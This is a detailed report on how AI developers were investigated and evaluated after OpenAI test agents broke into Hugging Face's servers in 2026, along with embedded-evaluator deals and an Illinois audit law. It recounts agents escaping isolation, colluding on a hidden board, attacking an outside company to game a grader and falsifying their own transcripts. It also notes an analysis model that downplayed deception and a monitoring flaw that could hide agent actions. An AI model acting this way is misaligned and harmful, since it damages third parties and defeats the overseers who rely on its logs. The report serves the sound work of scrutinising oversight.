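In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran tens of thousands of copies as agents, which work through a task without supervision, and meant to keep them off the internet and isolated from each other. Some agents got around both restrictions. Between July 11 and July 13, they broke into Hugging Face's servers, although nobody at OpenAI had told them to.

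Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on July 16. An alarm at OpenAI went off on July 19, and the next day the two companies found that they were looking at the same stolen credentials. OpenAI announced that it was responsible on July 21 and let in outside investigators on July 29. METR's earlier reviews had assessed Anthropic's arguments about what its models might do, while this investigation concerned harm that had already happened.

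### Who investigated, and on what terms

The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt. OpenAI and most press accounts describe the investigation as a joint effort by METR and Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Greenblatt is a Redwood employee who was working under contract for METR. Redwood Research's edition of the same report (2026) calls him Redwood's chief scientist. These descriptions are compatible, but they leave it unclear whether Redwood as an organisation was responsible for the findings.

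OpenAI asked for the investigation, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). As usual, METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the evidence.

The agreement covered seven questions about the period from June 26 to July 13, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they concealed their actions. OpenAI added one of the seven, on whether the test had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and how the company had handled the incident. According to The Decoder, METR had argued that a full inquiry should trace the root causes in training, which could take weeks or months.

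A September letter to OpenAI from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cites a New York Times report that the company dictated the investigation's terms and allowed access to only one week of data. METR's account largely supports this. OpenAI set the dates, and almost everything METR read was from July 7 or later.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report, and nearly all the evidence in an inquiry like this one is non-public. The one exception METR had secured in advance was the right to describe the scope and terms in general. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed METR to publish 30 of them word for word, and METR paraphrased some of the others. The published report states on its first page that, apart from cuts it mentions, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

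METR also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. It admits in a footnote that it worried its work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this worry affected "judgment calls" in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. It stands by its conclusions. Here, V in the truthful-reporting inequality includes invitations from every developer that might read the report. METR deserves credit for the admission, but readers cannot tell which sentences would otherwise have been harsher.

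### How two days became six

METR originally had two days on site. OpenAI gave it about 80 transcripts, which record an agent's actions and reasoning, and later about 200 more. OpenAI had selected all of them. METR received the full contents of the agents' secret shared message board late on the last day. It could request data and talk to staff, and it spoke to nine researchers in some depth over the whole investigation. It could not search OpenAI's systems itself or question the main model involved, which OpenAI had locked away.

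An investigator who sees only what a company selects cannot easily know what is missing, so METR tested its transcripts for gaps. On a second two-day visit in early August, it drew 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and METR found which agent had written only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and concluded that METR had roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

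OpenAI at first chose to go ahead without a fuller set of transcripts because assembling one would take too long. After METR wrote in its draft that it might be missing important events, OpenAI collected about 1,200 transcripts with a simple search and invited METR back for two more days. In the final set of about 1,300 transcripts, METR traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that had produced them and found a likely author for six more.

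METR's findings changed on its third visit, when it discovered that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. METR's right to describe the limits of its evidence probably helped it get the extra data, since OpenAI would otherwise have faced a published warning that most of the evidence was missing. Other evaluators could ask for the same right, and granting it would be little burden on the developer. But METR could not have insisted on a third visit, and six days is still far less than AEF-1's 20 business days.

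### Where the two reports differ

METR and OpenAI both published their reports on August 26. METR had not seen OpenAI's report, but OpenAI (2026) had announced in July that the outside assessment would inform its own. Both reports also relied on OpenAI's records. Agreement between them is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two fully independent reports would be.

METR and OpenAI agree that an unreleased research model did most of the damage and that the released GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. METR estimates that about 5% of the agents involved were running on Sol. Both also partly blame tasks that may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Neither organisation found much evidence that the agents were trying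 to deceive people rather than automated checks.

METR found that about 1,200 agents used the board, that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. It also found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, but none in which an agent tried to do so.

METR also found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated grader worked. They had worked out how to produce the test answers days earlier, but they expected the grader to reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's grader did not make that check. In July, Fortune (2026) had described the agents as looking for test answers in Hugging Face's datasets, and OpenAI's technical report still explains the incident mainly as an attempt to find solutions online. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published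 the same day, gives both explanations. The motive matters for prevention, because hiding the answers better would not have stopped agents that could already produce them.

METR's and OpenAI's accounts of tampering are harder to reconcile. METR found falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, and all the falsifications were apparently small experiments. OpenAI wrote that no tampering it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors use. Both statements could be true if those logs are different from the ones METR received, but outsiders cannot check whether they are.

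Only OpenAI could describe the warnings it had missed. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, an alarm led staff to the same kind of test that later produced the attack, and the people on call advised staff that they did not need to stop it. The agents caused an outage on July 4. OpenAI made repairs and resumed testing on July 7. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company failed to act on several warnings.

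OpenAI was candid to publish this, but under the terms of its investigation, METR could not check whether the list was complete or who had known what. METR also could not check OpenAI's claim that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI had the security firm CrowdStrike help validate its findings, but CrowdStrike was assisting OpenAI's lawyers, so it was hardly disinterested.

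The two reports leave some questions open. METR does not know why many of the agents stopped at once early on July 12, or whether they would have reached their goal. Agents had gained control of the system that held the message board by the time OpenAI copied it on July 20, so they could have altered the evidence, though METR thinks this unlikely. Forlini points out that OpenAI left out the exact instructions it had given the agents, and METR only summarised them. Researchers later found nearly 20,000 more posts, according to Senator Blumenthal's office, which took this as a sign that the operation was broader than OpenAI had acknowledged.

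### Analysis by one of the models under investigation

To read all 1,300 transcripts in six days, three people would each have had to finish about 72 a day, and many were millions of words or word fragments long. METR therefore delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which searched the transcripts, labelled behaviour and wrote well over 1,000 pages of findings.

METR warns that these agents were often unreliable and had much worse judgement than human researchers. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and METR did not notice for some time. Another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed the falsified entries. METR's staff checked samples by hand but found both the transcripts and the analysis hard to follow, and they expect some errors remain.

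The analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. METR noticed that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted harmful code to Hugging Face under a harmless description. One analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive, and a second suggested that the first might have overstated the problem. METR could not rule out that the model had misled it on purpose. A model from another developer might have been more neutral, but OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's system read its confidential records.

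This affects some of METR's findings more than others. The figure of 700 attackers is an estimate because it comes from Sol's classification of the transcripts. The 7% figure for falsified transcripts is probably too low, because METR found cases the search had missed. The number of messages is more reliable, since METR could count them with ordinary text searches.

### Three dismissals in October

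On October 1, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three researchers, whom the press named as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*). Some of the alleged violations involved work with an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. On October 9, OpenAI said it had uncovered "a significant breach of trust" and denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns (Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*).

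Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the investigation. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. He believes OpenAI actually dismissed him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

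Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied leaking intellectual property. In an open letter, the three researchers wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material (Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). Wang warned that the dismissals would discourage remaining employees from raising concerns or working closely with outsiders.

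Little beyond the dismissals has been independently confirmed. Judging by both sides' accounts, contact with an outside evaluator played some part. But OpenAI has not publicly identified the information it considers mishandled, and no outside body has published a review of the evidence. Each side has an interest in having its own version believed. It is also possible that the researchers broke a reasonable rule and that OpenAI would have overlooked the violation in employees who criticized it less.

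Whoever is right, the dismissals could make the next investigation harder. METR depended on employees to answer its questions and collect its data, and others may now hesitate to help. Developers and evaluators could agree in writing on what a contact may share, which would protect employees who follow the rules and make a real breach easier to prove. Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI replied that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors, and it reached agreements with evaluators in November.

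### What an investigator with legal powers could have done

The table applies the five questions to METR's inquiry and to an inquiry by a public body that can demand documents and testimony, as the NTSB can after an air crash.

| | METR's investigation | Public body with legal powers |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the investigator? | OpenAI | The law |
| Who pays? | METR's donors, with free use of OpenAI's models | Taxpayers or a levy on the industry |
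| Who grants access? | OpenAI, which set the dates and could refuse requests | The body sets the scope and can demand records |
| Who controls publication? | OpenAI could remove non-public information | The body, within legal limits on trade secrets |
| Who can punish a false report? | No regulator, and a backcheck would need OpenAI's records | Courts can punish witnesses who lie, and legislators can question the body |

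A public body could have started with the warnings in late May. It could have questioned the staff who let the test continue in June, obtained their messages, and compared the logs that OpenAI's monitors read with the transcripts METR received. It could also have looked for a wider pattern, which METR's terms excluded, including the other losses of control that California's lawsuit alleges.

However, California's complaint about OpenAI's replies to its subpoenas suggests that legal powers do not guarantee answers. An official inquiry would probably also have been slower, as NTSB investigations often are. METR published four weeks after reaching its agreement with OpenAI. Other developers were running similar tests that summer and needed to know quickly that agents might attack an outside company to fool a grader.

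METR also found OpenAI's researchers forthcoming, but the researchers might have been more guarded with officials who could penalise their employer. However, if a company later objects to what an employee said, the employee is in a stronger position having answered a legal demand than having helped voluntarily.

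## Evaluators embedded at Anthropic and OpenAI

METR had six days inside OpenAI to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. Less than three weeks after it published the results, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators much more access. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that urged AI companies to improve their models more slowly. In it, he committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, whose staff would work inside the company with access to its internal systems. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded the same day that OpenAI would also give outside evaluators "employee-like access".

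Both companies also promised evaluators editorial freedom. Amodei said that evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that they should have "editorial independence", according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express, *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Neither promise specified who would pay the evaluators, which employees they could talk to, or what a company could cut from their reports.

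### Five conditions from the evaluators' side

On September 18, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which sets out five conditions.

- Independence: evaluators control what they write and disclose their conflicts of interest. No frontier developer owns or governs them, does other significant business with them, or makes any payment depend on what they find.
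- Variety: a developer embeds several organisations with expertise in different risks, and lets them explain where they disagree with each other or with its employees.
- Transparency: evaluators disclose their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak to the company's board directly. The company has a limited time to request redactions, and only to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security.
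- Protection from retaliation: a company may not punish evaluators for unflattering findings, for instance by suing them, and their funding has to survive such findings.
- Access: evaluators see the same systems, data and premises as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, except for sensitive data about customers and other third parties. They can also talk to employees one to one.

A developer could pay its evaluator and still meet the letter's condition on independence, which rules out only payments that depend on the findings. The condition on retaliation partly addresses this problem by calling for funding that would continue after a damaging report.

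The signatories include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, but also employees of METR, SecureBio and the non-profit research lab Transluce, which would all benefit from better terms. Still, their demands are not unusual for inspectors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors have the same access as nuclear plant employees, and the commission publishes their reports.

### METR's team at Anthropic

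Anthropic announced three tiers of outside evaluator on October 15, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. The top tier, which so far includes only METR, adds access close to an employee's.

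Six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as the company's risk assessment teams. Anthropic's employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). METR funds this work itself.

The team has no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models. The open letter allows an exception for customer data but not for architecture. Anthropic fears leaks because evaluators may also work for its competitors, but it says it will try to share architectural details after an internal review when the matter justifies it (Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*). The restriction on architecture could matter, for example, to an evaluator who relies on a model's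 written reasoning and would want to know whether the model's design lets it do much of its reasoning without writing anything down.

METR can publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. This is an improvement on the March review, when Anthropic had a veto. Anthropic can still require redactions in narrow categories that it defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted text.

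UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* lists customer data, privileged information and architecture as things Anthropic can redact, while CNA and Infobae describe them as things METR cannot see. The difference matters because METR can judge a redaction only if it has read the redacted passage.

Anthropic also keeps the team's work separate from the rest of METR, and even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see it. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but it means few colleagues can tell whether the six have become too sympathetic to the people they share an office with.

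### SecureBio's probation

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, after a pilot review of the previous report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish once the review is finished.

Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports from new evaluators while they learn how its models work. A right to comment would be enough for Anthropic to correct any misunderstandings, without a right of approval. The arrangement also gives SecureBio a reason to soften its report, because Anthropic reads the report before deciding whether to promote SecureBio to a higher tier. That promotion is part of V in the truthful-reporting inequality.

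### Accenture, the evaluator with a stake in Claude

Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluator, the for-profit consulting firm Accenture, on September 18 in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture will test Anthropic's models and safeguards from the inside, and Faculty, its specialist AI business, leads the work. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such evaluations.

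Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work. Anthropic says it does this because the work is urgent, and that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources (The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*).

The business that Faculty's parent company, Accenture, does with Anthropic may be a larger conflict of interest than the payment. TechInformed reports that Accenture and Anthropic have a joint business group, which will train about 30,000 Accenture employees on Claude. Anthropic also describes a joint product that helps companies adopt its programming tool, Claude Code. Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). If Faculty reported that Claude was dangerous, the finding could hurt services that Accenture sells.

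This is hard to reconcile with the open letter, published the same day, which says that evaluators should have no other significant business with frontier developers. Accenture also looks more like a second party than a third party, since it buys Anthropic's products and has a stake in how well they do. Anthropic's requirements for evaluators of its most advanced models include financial and operational independence and the freedom to publish. Accenture appears to lack that independence, and SecureBio lacks the freedom to publish.

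Faculty may also have to judge its own earlier work. It worked with both Anthropic and OpenAI on AI safety before Accenture announced in January 2026 that it would buy Faculty (eWeek's *Accenture Expands AI Capabilities With Faculty Acquisition* (2026)).

One argument for the arrangement is that Accenture can provide many specialists quickly, while METR has struggled to hire. The agreement is not exclusive, and Anthropic expects Accenture to evaluate other developers too, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. Accenture also has reason to find faults in Claude before its own clients do. But it has less reason to publish them, and by DeAngelo's definition a good auditor has to do both. As of mid-October, neither company had announced what Faculty could see or publish.

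### The October negotiations over publication

METR's freedom to publish was in doubt until shortly before Anthropic's announcement. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as recently as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control over what embedded evaluators could publish. One of the two people said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had changed by October 8.

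Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had previously worked with had controlled their methods and conclusions and decided what to publish. OpenAI said it was seeking only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

The anonymous account could still be largely accurate despite these replies. Anthropic did not deny seeking control over new evaluators' reports, and SecureBio's terms give it such control. Approving a text is different from redacting it, as OpenAI says, but most of the evidence an embedded evaluator sees is confidential. Reuters had also seen a contract that prevented an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

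On October 14, METR proposed its own terms, asking developers to allow private interviews with employees and timely publication, and to be open about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic's announcement the next day met much of this. METR said its report would describe the scope, access and other limitations of its work (NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*).

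Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI who signed the letter, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", even if nobody says so. Better publication terms in contracts solve only part of this problem.

### What three weeks inside OpenAI turned up

OpenAI had tried embedded evaluation before Altman's pledge. From July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. The researchers could see internal code and documentation and speak to some technical employees. OpenAI employees accompanied them on site, and the computers they used stayed in the building.

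The two researchers found several new weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitoring system, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. Their findings are good evidence that outsiders with access to internal code can find problems a company's own staff have missed, even in three weeks.

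OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary, which they released 72 days after the exercise ended. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not disclose the redactions independently. METR and Redwood said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

### OpenAI's four agreements

On November 16 OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal calculations of AI models. OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary pledge that it and other companies signed in September. The agreements cover much narrower subjects than METR's work at Anthropic.

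**Apollo Research** will send six people for four months. They will check four claims: that training did not reward models for working against their developers, that tough tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo plans two public reports, according to its announcement, quoted at length in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

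The agreement limits Apollo to particular models and periods. OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but not because it is unfavourable (UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*). OpenAI also selects the employees Apollo can talk to, although Apollo can suggest others. If an employee OpenAI has not selected approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

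Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information, which the agreement calls attestation, or Apollo can establish it independently. This prevents Apollo from publishing rumours, but it also means that Apollo cannot report an employee's claim that managers ignored a warning without a document or the company's confirmation. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions.

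**METR** will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed. It can examine versions of the model from different stages of training, samples of the model's attempts at tasks, and records from OpenAI's monitoring. METR sets its own priorities within that run and the agreed access. This work is valuable because the terms of the Hugging Face investigation had excluded how the agents' behaviour arose in training. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on a broader study of the monitoring system, but they have not yet agreed on the study's scope.

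**Transluce** will judge how well OpenAI's own alignment tests work. Its pilot lasts six weeks from early December, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. That is longer than AEF-1's 20 business days, although it includes the holidays. OpenAI decides on any further access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

Transluce takes no payment, and OpenAI provides computing power, equipment and a workspace. Each team member needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI can reject people over security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. Such checks are reasonable, but the NRC rejected a proposal to let nuclear plants examine inspectors' personal histories in a similar way.

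Transluce will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about such models. This restriction could hide the most important findings. For example, an unreleased research model did most of the damage in the attack on Hugging Face, and Transluce would not be allowed to publish its findings about a similar model.

Transluce can, however, give its full, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and take disputes directly to that committee. This lets it bypass the managers whose work it is assessing, an option Carmen Segarra lacked at the New York Fed.

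**Goodfire** will help OpenAI's researchers monitor training runs and correct unwanted behaviour. It will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. Thezvi comments that this seems a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its autonomy, but it is awkward for Goodfire to independently assess a company that might buy it.

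### The engagements compared

In all eight engagements, the developer chose the evaluator, and no regulator oversees the evaluator or can punish it for a false report. The table compares the engagements on the other three questions and shows which of the letter's conditions each appears not to meet. It omits variety, because that condition applies to a developer's whole programme, and protection from retaliation, because neither company appears to have promised it in the form requested in the letter.

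| Engagement | Who pays? | Who grants access, and to what? | Who controls publication? | Conditions apparently missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | METR's donors | Anthropic: close to a risk assessor's access, except for three closed categories | METR, with redactions it can criticise | Access, in part |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Unclear | Anthropic: review of one chapter of a risk report | Anthropic must approve | Independence, transparency, access |
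| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic: "comparable to an employee's", details not settled by October | Not settled by October | Independence |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July and August | METR takes no fees; Redwood's funding for the pilot is unclear | OpenAI: monitoring system, some technical staff | Public summary only, with redactions they could not disclose | Transparency, access |
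| Apollo at OpenAI | Unclear | OpenAI: evidence on four claims, approved employees | Apollo, after redaction; employees' statements need confirmation | Transparency, access |
| METR at OpenAI | METR's donors | OpenAI: one large training run | METR, after redaction | Access |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Transluce, with computing and equipment from OpenAI | OpenAI: a few models, selected tests and records | Transluce, after redaction, on released models only | Transparency, access |
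| Goodfire at OpenAI | Unclear | OpenAI: "deep access", with few details | Some findings public, but mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Possibly independence |

METR's agreement with Anthropic comes closest to the letter. OpenAI does better on variety because its four assessors use different methods, but all four work on alignment and monitoring. Anthropic's evaluators also cover biological and chemical weapons.

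### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Several researchers think it did not. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). She said employees help an outsider find blind spots. Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly.

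Mikita Balesni, another of the three, recalled watching evaluators bargain with OpenAI for small improvements in access shortly before he left. He wrote that he asked colleagues why they were having these conversations when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer.

Korbak and Balesni have reason to be hostile to OpenAI. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) makes similar criticisms and discloses that the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. The evaluators' terms still support these criticisms. Transluce, which had reason to speak well of its new partner, wrote that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's scope is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed in October.

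Thezvi also objects that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. In this report's terms, OpenAI has arranged evaluations but not an audit. Anthropic, by contrast, wants embedded evaluators to verify that it keeps its safety commitments, and METR may report on the company's practices.

OpenAI responds that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It says assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and can request official statements about things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company is giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

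The lack of an official standard is a fair reason to start with pilots, but it explains the restrictive terms less well, because the open letter and Anthropic's agreement with METR were already public. There is some evidence that OpenAI will go further. It and Transluce plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would also cover how test results affect model release decisions. Thezvi, who thinks OpenAI has broken its promise for now, still welcomes the agreements because OpenAI made them voluntarily and the assessors are credible.

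### METR's ties, size and lack of authority

Critics of Anthropic's programme have focused on the evaluator, METR. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and employees. METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives.

That addresses concerns about money but not about friendships and family ties. METR began as part of the Alignment Research Center, which received money in 2022 on the recommendation of Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. Holden Karnofsky, one of Open Philanthropy's leaders at the time, is married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic and Dario Amodei's sister. This tie is distant, since it concerns an early donor to METR's parent organisation, and it gives nobody at Anthropic a say in METR's reports, but it shows how small the field is. METR could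 address much of the criticism by disclosing any close relationships between its six embedded employees and Anthropic's staff, as the NRC requires of its resident inspectors.

The team's size is a more practical problem. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects the team to spend most of its capacity keeping up with internal documents and points out that large banks get whole teams of examiners, but he would still rather have the six than nobody.

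Six people can do a lot more than earlier evaluators could. Apollo's six at OpenAI will put in about 500 working days over four months, while the three investigators of the Hugging Face attack had 18 between them. But a larger team would still have to choose what to examine, so its reports should state which parts of the company it did not examine.

METR also has no power over Anthropic beyond publication. Unlike a regulator, it cannot delay a model's release or require Anthropic to fix it. Anthropic admits that its comparison with bank supervision is imperfect. Some critics think using private auditors repeats accounting's conflicts of interest and want governments to regulate AI companies instead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*.

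METR has one advantage over a bank examiner in that it can tell the public what it finds. Whether publicity can make up for the powers it lacks depends on how much Anthropic fears a bad report.

### Trade secrets and security

The companies' main argument for restrictions is that evaluators could carry secrets to a competitor. This is a practical concern because METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. Details of how a company trains its models can be very valuable to a rival, and both companies may soon go public.

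The evaluators' own security may also be a concern. METR disclosed in August that earlier in the year attackers had stolen a key to the account it uses for public AI models. The key gave access only to those models, but an organisation that stores a developer's confidential records would be an attractive target.

According to Reuters, the companies and evaluators have discussed two further precautions. One is to have a developer's employees observe embedded teams at work, which could discourage other employees from speaking candidly. The other is to bar evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. If that applied to whole organisations, METR would have to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI, and the public would lose an evaluator that can compare them. Applying it only to individuals would have fewer drawbacks, and Anthropic already does something similar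 by separating METR's team from its colleagues.

Having evaluators work on company computers, as OpenAI did in the summer pilot, protects secrets without limiting what the evaluators can read. It does not settle what they can publish, because information about a model's training can be both a trade secret and the best evidence of a risk. At present the developer decides in each case whether secrecy or disclosure matters more, and the evaluator can at most object in public.

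### Google, Meta and xAI

Google, Meta and xAI have signed the White House Accord, but none appears to have announced embedded evaluators by late November. The open letter cites statements supporting the idea by Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, also welcomed embedded evaluators, but cautioned that a handful of organisations should not control oversight.

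Google and Meta have at least given outsiders temporary access to internal models for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Each participating company approved which non-public information METR could disclose, which gave it more control over the published evidence than Anthropic now has over METR's reports.

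## Laws and pledges that require outside audits

Anthropic and OpenAI invited their embedded evaluators, and no US law in force in November 2026 requires either company to keep them. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups objected that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They asked Congress to make independent audits mandatory, as one US state had already done.

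### The annual audit in Illinois

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026. Starting January 1, 2028, it requires every large frontier developer to hire a third party for an independent audit once a year. The law covers developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

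The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with one section of the Act, which requires it to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer tests for dangerous abilities, secures its unreleased models and manages the risks of using models internally. The developer must also issue a report with each new model and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from internal use. The section also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

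Because the developer writes the framework, it largely sets the criteria for its own audit. A company that promised only light testing could pass by doing just that. But the auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the managers responsible for safety have enough authority.

The audit Illinois requires does not directly cover the duty to report incidents, because that duty is in a different section of the law. An auditor would check whether the developer followed its own procedures for handling incidents, but would not have to check whether it reported the incidents to the state. This may be an oversight, since Illinois will accept a federal audit in place of its own only if the federal audit covers incident reporting, which suggests that the drafters thought theirs did too.

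#### Who counts as independent

For an audit to be independent under the Act, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the result. The auditor must also have experience working with experts on frontier AI safety. The auditor's report must name the people who worked on the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest and carry the lead auditor's signature.

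The Illinois General Assembly did not define "financial interest". Owning shares would clearly count, but a consulting contract might not. If courts read the phrase narrowly, a firm like Accenture, which has a large business built on Claude, could audit Anthropic. Unlike the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the Illinois Act also does not ban auditors from selling consulting to audit clients, require lead partners to rotate or impose a cooling-off period.

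The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Unlike a listed company, it can switch auditors the next year without explaining why, though readers could notice a new name on the published report.

#### What the auditor and the public can see

The auditor has a legal right to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. Evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI have no such right, since their access comes from contracts.

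The developer can still impose security rules, such as requiring the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises and forbidding copying or even note-taking. Without notes, an auditor would have little to show anyone who later wanted to check its work. The Act also refers only to "materials", so an auditor who wanted to test a model or interview employees might first have to argue that doing so was necessary.

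Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a copy of the report. It may redact what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, but it must describe the kind of information it removed and why. The Act does not give the auditor the right to dispute redactions in public, a right METR has at Anthropic. The developer may also bind the auditor to confidentiality.

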